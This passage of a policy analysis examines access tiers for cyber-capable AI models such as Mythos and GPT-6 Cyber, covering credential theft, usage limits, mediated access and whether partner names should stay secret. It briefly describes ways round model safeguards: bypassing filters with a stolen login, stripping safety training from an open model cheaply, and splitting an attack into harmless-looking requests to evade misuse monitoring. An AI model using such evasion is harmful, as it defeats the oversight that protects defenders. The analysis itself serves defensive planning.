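The developer also has to judge each defender's maturity (its ability to use the model securely) and criticality (how much other people depend on it). More capable models usually require more mature defenders. A small water utility might be critical but immature, so it would need a safer product or outside help instead of full access.

The proposal includes four sample schemes. The last column of the table is an inference from their descriptions.

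| Scheme | Approach | Who gets access | What a thief could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for innovators | Promote | Many startups and established vendors that build security products for critical infrastructure | Little, if the model is low-risk |
| Authorized researchers | Manage | Many vetted researchers, who may write exploits under monitoring | A login that can produce exploits |
| Rapid response force | Manage | A small group of "keystone" defenders that fix software and improve threat detection | A powerful login and many unpatched flaws |
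| Testing as a service | Deny by default | Very few operators, who run simulated attacks on other organizations | The operator's login and its clients' weaknesses |

Project Glasswing most resembles the rapid response force. The researchers warned that the selected defenders would become valuable targets. Their top tier has this problem from the start because it gives the fullest access to organizations they already describe as high-value targets for states. This is hard to avoid because the companies best placed to fix widely used software also make the software that spies most want to break.

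### What developers require now

Anthropic's three tiers differ in more than the kinds of work they allow. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the current rules:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Testing firms and in-house teams that simulate attacks | Teams authorized to test critical systems, such as power grids and flight software |
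| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None, and the US government takes part in the review |
| Main security requirements | Multi-factor login | Phishing-resistant login, background checks, organization-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |

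Every tier includes the Mythos models, so an independent researcher with a paid plan and Defense Access can use a model that only about 50 organizations had in April. The higher tiers now differ from the lower ones in having fewer safeguards on the model.

Individuals must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs independent proof of its work, such as a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for finding a CVE. A small firm without such proof can show that it has been registered for at least a year, advertises testing services, employs two certified testers and has done recent work.

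A patient intelligence service could probably build a front company that meets the conditions for access, and would then have no need to steal it from a partner. Weak vetting may therefore reduce attacks on partners while making misuse of the model more likely, so a developer shouldn't treat a year without attacks on its partners as proof that the program is safe.

An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* rules also lists reasons for refusing applicants, including the risk that someone will pass the capabilities on, the risk that a government could compel access, and a customer base of mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement agencies. Microsoft faced the same concern about compelled access with Chinese members of its early-warning program.

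Anthropic can enforce some requirements itself. Its developer console keeps a workspace inactive until it has the settings its tier requires, and an organization that exceeds its user limit loses access in all its workspaces. But Anthropic asks the organization to attest that background checks and device controls are in place. A careless partner could attest to controls that work badly, which would help an attacker.

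The weakest part of this design is that it puts the existing Glasswing partners in Specialized Access, although Anthropic writes that most critical infrastructure organizations doing defensive work don't need that tier. The partners moved there without needing new approval for current models. Many of them mainly search and repair their own code. Moving those partners to Defense Access by default, and making them apply for more, would leave attackers less to steal from each one. Partners can already limit access themselves by giving the highest tier only to the few employees whose work needs it.

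OpenAI runs a similar program called Daybreak. According to OpenAI, individuals, companies and governments can apply for its Blue level, and a company's administrator has to submit the company's request. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks, and whether the applicant can strengthen security for others. Individual users have to turn on stronger account protection. In rules from May, OpenAI let organizations attest that they used phishing-resistant login instead.

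The strongest model goes to fewer customers. GPT-6 Cyber launched on November 5 to selected members of the Daybreak Red level, with the other members to follow, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The model wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model, so access to it is probably worth much more to a thief than access to its predecessors was.

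According to *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should help stop it from accidentally entering someone else's system during a legitimate test. The training is less useful against someone who steals access, because they could set a different scope and claim to have permission.

Google's Fairwind Program is larger, with more than 650 partners, according to The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026). It gives priority to defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecom companies. Google built the program's model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, to prioritize fixing flaws over exploiting them. That should make a stolen login only somewhat less useful for attacks, because the model is better than Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities and a thief could write the exploits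 with another tool.

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks belong to both Fairwind and Glasswing. One break-in at either company could expose logins to two developers' models, and neither developer controls how well the company protects the other's logins.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three levels of access for AI in general. Systems for learning would have limited abilities and could be open to anyone. Systems for "exploration", such as research and product development, would require more identification and monitoring as they became more capable. Only vetted organizations could use frontier systems, and the operator would log all use and be able to cut it off.

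One proposal assigns each system to a level based on its capability, autonomy, area of use, purpose and safety record. If these factors indicate different levels, the highest applies, so calling a dangerous model educational wouldn't make it easier to get. The proposal would have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, set the levels, because nobody outside verifies the classification when developers classify their own models.

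This proposal gives less guidance on how to divide access among the users of a single dangerous model. Mythos would probably belong to the frontier level, which would exclude the independent researchers whom Anthropic admits to Defense Access. Anthropic is in effect treating a heavily filtered Mythos as a less dangerous system, which is reasonable if the filters work. The Defense Access filters blocked 46 of 50 tasks in Anthropic's test, but that test used Opus 5.5, not Mythos. A thief who bypassed the filters would have the model's full abilities, which is a reason to check the identity of Defense Access users as well.

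An independent body would create a new risk because it would need records of who has access to frontier systems. Anyone who stole those records would have a list of targets across every developer's program.

### Making a stolen login less useful

The most important safeguard is keeping the model on computers the developer controls. Toh and Jain point out that a developer that hosts its model can limit use, investigate abuse and revoke access, but loses these powers over any copy that someone downloads. If the model is hosted, an attacker who steals a partner's access can use it only until the developer revokes that access.

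How long a thief can use a stolen login depends partly on the kind of credential. Programs often connect to a model with an API key, a long password stored in a file or in code. Anthropic requires Defense Access users to replace these keys at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random moment in a seven-day life would work for another three and a half days on average, compared with about six months for a key that lasted a year.

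From December 15, Defense Access will no longer allow such keys. Anthropic's recommended replacement issues temporary credentials with limited permissions (Anthropic, *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*, 2026). An intruder who copies one of these credentials has little time to use it, but an intruder who still controls the partner's system can keep requesting new ones. Short-lived credentials therefore mainly stop intruders who steal a credential and don't stay in the system.

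For people, the equivalent safeguard is a physical security key. Its secret stays on the device, so an attacker can't copy it remotely like a password, according to IT Brief New Zealand. This would help against fake login pages and reused passwords like the one behind the Mozilla theft. It would not stop an employee who logs in for a friend, or malware that takes over a computer after login. Organization-controlled devices and limits on outbound traffic protect better against those.

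The April access to Mythos shows why these controls need to work together. One member of the Discord group worked for the contractor, so he could probably have used a security key himself. He would have had more trouble sharing access with the others if the model had accepted requests only from the contractor's own computers.

Usage limits reduce what a thief can do before anyone notices. Suppose 25 employees of a partner share one key that allows 1,000 code scans a day. A thief who holds the key for three and a half days can run 3,500 scans. If each employee instead has a separate login limited to 40 scans a day, the partner can still run 1,000 a day, but a thief with one login can run only 140 scans in the same three and a half days. A sudden rise in scans is also easier to notice in one employee's account than in a shared one.

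Someone who steals an account must not be able to raise its usage limit easily. Anthropic's Max plan lets subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable combined, then continue with paid credits if that option is on. This rule seems to be meant to control cost, and a thief could get past the limit by running up the victim's bill.

Permission can also expire when a project ends. If a partner needed full access for only two months a year, and the risk of theft depended only on how long it had access, its risk would be five-sixths lower than with year-round access. This works for a single large search of old code, but less well for the many partners that, Anthropic reports, check new software with Mythos before releasing it, because they need the model all year.

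### Mediated access and its operators

Mediated access goes further, because customers can't direct the model at all. Anthropic offers two forms for companies that serve others. In a managed service, the company's staff run the model and give customers only finished work, such as patched code or a report. In a constrained product, customers use a tool built on the model but never see its raw output. Anthropic reviews each service or product separately and does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model.

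A thief would get much less use from a stolen customer login to such a product than from a login to Mythos, but could still upload another company's code and ask for suggested patches, which would show where the flaws are. The operator therefore has to check that customers own or maintain the code they submit. Anthropic makes this a condition of managed services.

The operator becomes a more valuable target, as RSA did. Suppose 50 organizations each have their own login and a 1 percent chance each year of a break-in that exposes both the login and their findings. The chance that at least one login is stolen in a given year is 39 percent. If a single operator with the same risk serves all 50, the chance falls to 1 percent.

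Findings would be more exposed, however. With separate logins, one organization would have its findings exposed every two years on average. With the operator, the average would double to about one a year, because customers still have their own copies and a break-in at the operator could expose all 50 sets at once. Deleting the operator's copies after delivery would remove most of that increase.

Mediated access is therefore better at protecting the model than the findings. It also suits organizations that couldn't secure a login to a powerful model or wouldn't know how to use one. In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models, and it is sending engineers on site to help defenders of critical infrastructure.

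### Leaving fewer findings to steal

The number of unpatched flaws at a partner depends on how quickly it finds and fixes them. A partner that finds 100 serious flaws a month and fixes each in two weeks has about 47 unfixed at any time. If fixes take eight weeks, it has about 190. A thief could then steal information about four times as many unfixed flaws, even though the model and the login are the same.

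A partner can reduce its stock of known but unfixed flaws by fixing them faster or by searching more slowly. If nobody has time to fix the next hundred flaws, finding them now mainly adds to what a thief could copy. But attackers may find the same flaws on their own, so it makes sense to keep searching the most exposed code. Anthropic wrote in June that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. It says it launched a $35 million fund in August to help secure open-source software.

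AI can speed up repairs by writing patches, but these patches can introduce new risks, according to findings by the security companies 1Password and Veracode cited in The Hacker News. People therefore still need to review patches for important software.

Partners should store their findings separately from the accounts that run the model, and divide the findings by product. If a company splits its records of 50 unpatched flaws evenly among ten separate stores, an intruder with one employee's account might get only five of them. Exploit code needs the strictest access controls because it saves a thief the most work, and a partner can often delete it once the fix passes its tests.

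Contractors need the same rules as the partners they work for. Anthropic tells organizations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply to the program separately. An earlier version of OpenAI's rules limited access to internal users and excluded third parties. But a firm that only sorts bug reports may never need to log in to a model, so rules about logins wouldn't cover it. Partners should require such firms to have the same storage, device and login protections as their own, and should send them only the reports they are working on.

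The developer's own suppliers need these rules too, as the April access to Mythos showed.

### The effect of size

Adding partners gives attackers more places to try. If each partner has an independent chance p of a compromise in a given year, the chance of at least one among n partners is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1 percent chance at each:

| Partners | Expected compromises a year | Chance of at least one |
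|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 39 percent |
| 200 | 2 | 87 percent |
| 650 | 6.5 | 99.9 percent |

The 1 percent figure is only an illustration. With 200 partners, each would have to cut its risk to about 0.25 percent to keep the overall chance at 39 percent.

The chance that at least one partner is compromised is the better measure of the risk to logins, because a second login to the same model adds little if the first still works. Each partner holds different findings, so the risk to those is better measured by the expected number of compromised partners.

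The partners' risks are probably not independent. Many partners rely on the same cloud platforms, login services and contractors, so one failure could expose several at once. Suppose half of each partner's 1 percent annual risk comes from a shared supplier whose failure would expose everyone. With 200 partners, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is 63 percent, compared with 87 percent if the risks were independent, but there is a 0.5 percent chance that all 200 are exposed together. The expected number of compromises hardly changes. Assuming independence would therefore greatly understate the chance of a mass compromise, though it would overstate the chance of at least one.

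Each partner's risk may also depend on how many partners there are. If attackers can make only a fixed number of serious attempts a year and spread them evenly, expanding from 50 partners to 200 cuts each one's risk to a quarter, and the chance of at least one compromise stays near 39 percent. But a larger program may admit weaker organizations, and attackers can look for the weakest. If the 150 new partners each had a 2 percent risk, the chance of at least one compromise would rise to 97 percent.

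Wider access may still reduce total harm. Suppose a program grows from 50 to 200 partners, and each of the 150 newcomers prevents one unit of harm a year by fixing its software. On the original assumptions, the expansion raises the chance of a stolen login by 47 percentage points, so it reduces total harm unless a stolen login would cause more than about 320 units. Adding a partner whose software serves 100 million people could have a large benefit. A stolen login is also likely to do less damage if the developer can cut it off within days than if it works for months.

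An access tier's safeguards should depend on how many users it has. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need advanced cyber tools. If 200,000 users each had a 1 percent chance per year of having their login stolen, thieves would get about 2,000 logins a year. No realistic security rule would prevent all of those thefts, so a stolen login in a tier that large has to do little harm. Accounts with few safeguards should remain rare. If all 200 Glasswing partners filled their 25 places in Specialized Access, 5,000 people would have such accounts, which seems too many.

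### Objections

All these controls make the models less useful to defenders. Anthropic warns that even approved users may meet refusals for permitted work. The 46 tasks blocked in its test of Defense Access, 92 percent of the total, measured attack skills that many defenders never need, so that percentage doesn't show how much value the tier loses. But a team that needs to develop exploits may have to wait more than two weeks for Red Team Access. Anthropic gives qualified applicants the lower tier while they wait.

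Requirements such as certified testers, managed devices and background checks are routine for a bank but expensive for a three-person security firm. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how the two companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools, giving those defenders a commercial advantage. Defense Access for individuals and free scans for open-source projects partly address this problem, but small firms that do offensive testing have less help. A developer could let these firms work on computers it secures and monitors, so they wouldn't have to build that protection themselves.

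Some partners won't want the developer to monitor their use. Anthropic generally requires program members to let it retain their data so that it can detect misuse, and people may review what its automated systems flag. The data can include a company's source code and its unpatched flaws. Retention helps catch a thief, but it also puts many partners' findings in one place, which makes the developer a more attractive target.

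Organizations with an existing exemption can use the program for internal work without data retention. That protects their secrets, but a thief could split an attack into many requests that each look harmless, and nobody would have the full record. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is meant to detect misuse across requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that it entered public beta in November. This seems better than keeping no records or having the provider keep them, as long as an intruder who gets into the customer's cloud can't also delete the records.

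The last objection is that the restrictions may soon be pointless. In June, Anthropic warned that other companies could release similar models without safeguards. Safeguards also offer little protection once a model's weights are public. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that removed the safety training from one open model for less than $200 of computing.

If an open model were as capable as Mythos, attackers would gain much less from stealing a partner's login, and developers would have little reason to make defenders wait for access. Developers should therefore review each restriction as public models improve. Anthropic has begun to do this. According to The Hacker News, in September it started letting Fable 5.1, which is generally available, identify software vulnerabilities, but it still expected to redirect penetration testing and exploit writing to other models.

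## Whether partner names can and should be kept secret

Good login rules, usage limits and monitoring work whether or not attackers know who the partners are. If it worked, keeping the names secret would add protection for little effort. SiliconANGLE quoted Justin Beals, who runs the security startup Strike Graph, as saying that "opacity is not a security strategy", but he also expected the organizations cleared to use such models to become high-value targets. If access makes an organization a target, hiding who has it could help.

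### The case for secrecy

The argument for keeping a partner's name secret has four premises, and it fails if any of them is false:

1. Attackers don't already know or assume that the organization has access.
2. Learning about the access would change whom they attack.
3. Everyone who knows the name can keep it secret.
4. The protection is worth more than the secrecy costs.

Whether the arguments about keeping names secret hold depends on the partner. A partner might be a famous cloud company, a little-known vendor whose software runs in many factories, or one person who maintains a popular open-source library.

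Publishing a partner's name gives attackers new information only if they weren't already sure it had access. In the earlier worked example, access added 8 to a company's value as a target. If attackers were already 95 percent sure that the cloud company had access, naming it would raise its expected value by only 0.4. The 95 percent is invented, as are the other guesses below. The maintainer's access is worth less because individuals can get only Defense Access, which has stronger filters.

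| Partner | Value that access adds | Attackers' guess before naming | Value that naming adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 8 | 95 percent | 0.4 |
| Little-known vendor | 8 | 2 percent | 7.8 |
| Lone maintainer | 2 | 10 percent | 1.8 |

Publishing even a surprising name changes little if spies were already attacking the organization, as they surely are with a large cloud company. The vendor may never have interested a foreign intelligence service, so publishing its name could prompt the first serious attempt. The effect on the maintainer is harder to judge. Anyone who wants to tamper with the library can already see who runs it, and a stolen Defense account is of limited use. But a lone maintainer has no security staff, and attackers can write to a named person directly, as North Korean hackers did with security researchers.

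A partner's name gets harder to keep secret as more people learn it. Suppose 20 people at the vendor know about its access and each has a 2 percent chance per year of revealing it. The chance that the name comes out is then about 33 percent within a year and 10 percent within three months. If 500 people know at the cloud company, a leak within a year is almost certain. If the maintainer has told nobody, the risk is 2 percent a year.

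All three also depend on the people at the developer, and perhaps in government, who hold the full list. If 30 people hold it and each has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking it, the chance that every name gets out within a year is 26 percent. This is the much larger risk for the maintainer, who cannot reduce it by being discreet.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. The cloud company would give up good publicity for almost no protection. The vendor couldn't tell customers that it checks its code with Mythos, but staying hidden is probably worth that. The maintainer would give up very little. The case for secrecy is weak for the cloud company, good for the vendor and fairly good for the maintainer, before counting what the public loses by not knowing.

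### How membership comes out

When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, it described the new partners by number, industry and importance but declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The announcement gave no reason, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have given one since. One possible reason is that some partners wanted discretion, although the evidence for this concerns their findings rather than their membership. Partners had originally asked for confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic later loosened so they could share what they found, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*.

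At least six partner names became public by June 4 anyway. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported one of them a day before the announcement. ComplexDiscovery's *Glasswing widens* traces several others to the Financial Times, which relied on a person familiar with the matter. Stockopedia's *South Korea secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says* and Digital Today carried the official Korean statements.

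| Organization | Who disclosed its membership |
|---|---|
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg |
| NATO | The Financial Times' source |
| Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix | The Financial Times' source, followed by the Korean press |
| SK Telecom | The Financial Times' source, then the company itself |
| KISA, South Korea's internet security agency | South Korea's science ministry |

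The login company Okta confirmed its own membership, though the accounts ComplexDiscovery cites differ on whether it joined in April or June. Governments also talk about each other's membership. Herald Business reported that South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told journalists on May 29 that Japan had joined Anthropic's consortium.

The six reported names are only 4 percent of the roughly 150 newcomers, and all belong to large companies or public bodies. None is a small vendor or a local water company. Secrecy therefore failed mainly for the partners that needed it least, probably because journalists are more interested in organizations like NATO than in companies that make valve controllers. But the Financial Times also had a list of 14 countries, so its source may have known many more names than the newspaper printed, and a spy could look for the same source.

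Partners also reveal themselves through their work. ComplexDiscovery reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. *'Claude Mythos AI' directory*, an online reading list, includes posts about what the model found at Cloudflare and in curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, and an evaluation by the security company XBOW. But a finding credited to Mythos doesn't prove that the software's maintainer has access, because Anthropic scans open-source code itself. An attacker who built a target list from such credits would include some maintainers who had only received a bug report.

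Partner names could also come out through investor filings, though none of the June names did. American listed companies must describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk. They don't have to name their tools, but a company may want to mention Mythos to reassure shareholders. ComplexDiscovery expects that insurers may start asking about access to such models, and that people suing a company after a breach may demand the model's findings. A vendor can't easily refuse a court order, whereas it can choose not to issue a press release and can ask its engineers to leave Mythos off their LinkedIn profiles.

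### The dispute over the US government's list

The US government keeps a similar list, and a nonprofit has gone to court over it. An executive order signed on June 2 called for a voluntary framework that lets the government examine powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Selected "trusted partners" also get early access. The government's list of these partners is separate from Glasswing's, though the two probably overlap.

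The administration finished the framework around August 1 and discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies at the White House three days later. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the rules or the list of partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign governments were among the partners.

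The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. Two weeks later the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the two sides also reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents.

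On October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes 28 of them as messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before its release. The government said the partners' names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes. It invoked exemptions for national security, shared cybersecurity information and confidential business information, and warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage". As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds.

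The risk of attracting attackers could justify withholding the partners' names. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the seven-page framework, because the government could explain how it chooses partners without identifying any of them. The government invoked the national security exemption for the framework too, which covers only classified information. But an unnamed White House official suggested in August that the framework was unclassified, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). Either the official was wrong or the government classified it later.

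### What publication would achieve

The best argument for publishing names is that outsiders could check who gets favored treatment. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues that the administration has used its regulatory power to pit companies against one another and has retaliated against AI companies. Justin Hendrix, who runs Tech Policy Press, told the court that he wanted to investigate whether access to the framework and other unpublished details had favored government insiders or benefactors, but couldn't because so little was public. While the partner list is secret, outsiders also can't tell whether favoritism affected who got early access to the models.

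Scrutiny can also catch mistakes unrelated to favoritism. The White House objected to SK Telecom's membership only after Anthropic had admitted the company. Publishing the proposed members in advance might have prompted the objection sooner, though a private check by officials would have done the same.

Secrecy can also distort competition. Arthur Rothrock, whose company Legion LegalTech builds software on these models, told the court that he didn't know whether his competitors had early access and had no way to apply for it. The investor Tom Chavez argued that a secret system favors established companies, because young startups have no lobbyists to find out the rules. Both have a commercial interest in the outcome, but the complaint is reasonable. Publishing the criteria and an application form would resolve most of the complaint. Rothrock still couldn't find out whether a rival has early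 access unless the names were published too, and the rival may have a fair reason to keep that private.

A public list might also serve two needs that can be met without one. A software maker can publish a contact address for security reports without saying which AI models it uses, so people who find a flaw know whom to warn. Customers who want to know whether anyone has checked the software they depend on can ask their supplier in confidence. A contract that stops partners from talking would be a more serious obstacle. In a letter quoted by Tech Brew, US Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote that no contract should keep an organization from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Anthropic's looser agreements largely meet that concern without a public list.

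Publishing partner names might also deter attackers, who may avoid a company that has used Mythos to repair its systems. The handgun-permit studies give this idea only mixed support, and in any case a company can publicize its repairs without revealing that it has access to Mythos.

The scrutiny argument is therefore the hardest to answer without publishing the names. It is stronger for a government's list than for a private developer's, because officials are using public power to decide which companies get ahead.

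### Kerckhoffs's principle

Beals's remark about opacity reflects an old rule in cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Thousands of soldiers use the method, so an army can't keep it secret, but it can quickly replace a stolen key. Modern cryptographers usually publish their designs so that other experts can find mistakes.

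Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even if attackers know its design, as long as the keys are secret. In a restricted-access program, the design consists of the login rules, usage limits and monitoring, and the keys are the partners' credentials. The principle implies that a partner should be safe even if its membership is public. It also supports publishing the security requirements, as Anthropic does for its access tiers, because outside experts may spot a weakness in them.

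Publishing a list of partners doesn't bring the security benefit of publishing a design, because experts can't improve a partner's defenses by reading its name. The list also differs from a key, because a partner can't replace its membership after a leak the way it can replace a password. Similarly, a bank may use a well-known model of safe and still not announce which branch holds the most cash on a given night.

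The principle allows a partner to use secrecy as an additional layer of defense, but not to depend on it. Suppose a partner faces ten serious attempts a year, and good defenses limit each one's chance of success to 5 percent. The chance of a break-in is 40 percent a year. If secrecy halves the number of attempts, the chance falls to 23 percent, and if the name leaks, it returns to 40 percent. If a partner relied on secrecy and had weaker defenses, so that each attempt had a 20 percent chance of success, its yearly chance of a break-in after a leak would be 89 percent.

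### Between a full list and silence

A developer doesn't have to choose between publishing every name and publishing none.

| Choice | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria and totals | All names, while applicants can see the rules | Outsiders can't check whether the developer follows its rules |
| Name only obvious targets | Small vendors and individuals | Nobody can question the least visible choices |
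| Name partners after a delay | Partners in their first months | Criticism comes too late to affect early access |
| Let each partner decide | Partners that know of a particular danger | The public sees mostly companies that like publicity |
| Show an auditor the full list | All names, with some check on favoritism | The public has to trust the auditor |
| Plant marked decoy accounts | No names directly, but a leak may show | Someone has to keep the decoys believable |

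A developer could combine these choices by naming willing cloud companies immediately, vendors later, and individual maintainers only if they ask, while an auditor checks all three groups. This would give up little useful secrecy and still subject the whole selection to some outside scrutiny.

A total for a small category can help attackers identify a partner. If a developer says it has admitted one mobile carrier in South Korea, which has three major ones, an attacker can guess correctly a third of the time. In the earlier worked example, hiding among three firms didn't stop the attacker from switching targets. Developers should combine small categories, such as by reporting carriers across all of Asia. According to ComplexDiscovery, the technology analyst Carmi Levy worried that even announcing the June expansion would lead attackers to expect more targets, but a total for the whole program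 doesn't help them pick one.

Naming obvious targets as partners can expose companies outside the program. If a developer names nine of the ten largest cloud companies, readers will conclude that the tenth has no access, and attackers may expect it to have more unfixed flaws. The developer can reduce this problem by saying that the list is incomplete and leaving some famous partners off it.

Partner names could be published after a delay, as software flaws usually are. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* describes the usual wait for flaws as 90 days. A similar wait before naming a partner would protect its bug records better than its login. Suppose a vendor's first scan finds 500 flaws and the vendor fixes half of the remaining ones each month. After three months, a thief would find only about 63 unfixed flaws in the records, but the login would be as useful to the thief as before. It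 would be safer to name a small vendor only after its access ends, provided that happens within a year or two.

Naming only the partners that consent makes the silent ones harder to identify. Suppose 20 of 1,000 similar firms have access, so attackers give each firm a 2 percent chance of being a partner. If ten partners agree to be named, the other ten remain among 990 unnamed firms, and attackers' estimate for each falls to about 1 percent. However, a partner's contractors may hold its bug reports and have no say in whether it attracts attention, so the partner should at least warn them before it makes an announcement.

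An auditor could compare accepted applicants with rejected ones and look for signs that the developer favored its investors, its biggest customers or political allies. To avoid creating another copy that could be stolen, the auditor could inspect the list at the developer's office and take away only the results. The developer could also publish a hash of the list each month, as Anthropic does with its records of unpatched flaws, so that it couldn't change the list later without being detected. It should hash the whole list together with a long random number. If it hashed each name separately, an attacker could hash every company in a business directory and look for matches.

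Developers can use decoys to detect leaks of the partner list. The developer gives each holder of the list a copy with a few invented partners that appear in no other copy, each with a working email address and a fake account. If someone sends a tailored message to an employee of an invented partner, that copy has probably leaked. Automated scans aren't evidence of a leak, since they reach every address on the internet.

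Planting decoys in a partner list works better against attackers who target many names than against selective ones. If a list has 200 real partners and five decoys, an attacker who picks 20 names at random has a 40 percent chance of hitting at least one decoy. An attacker who picks three has a 7 percent chance, and one who targets only companies they have heard of will never hit a decoy.
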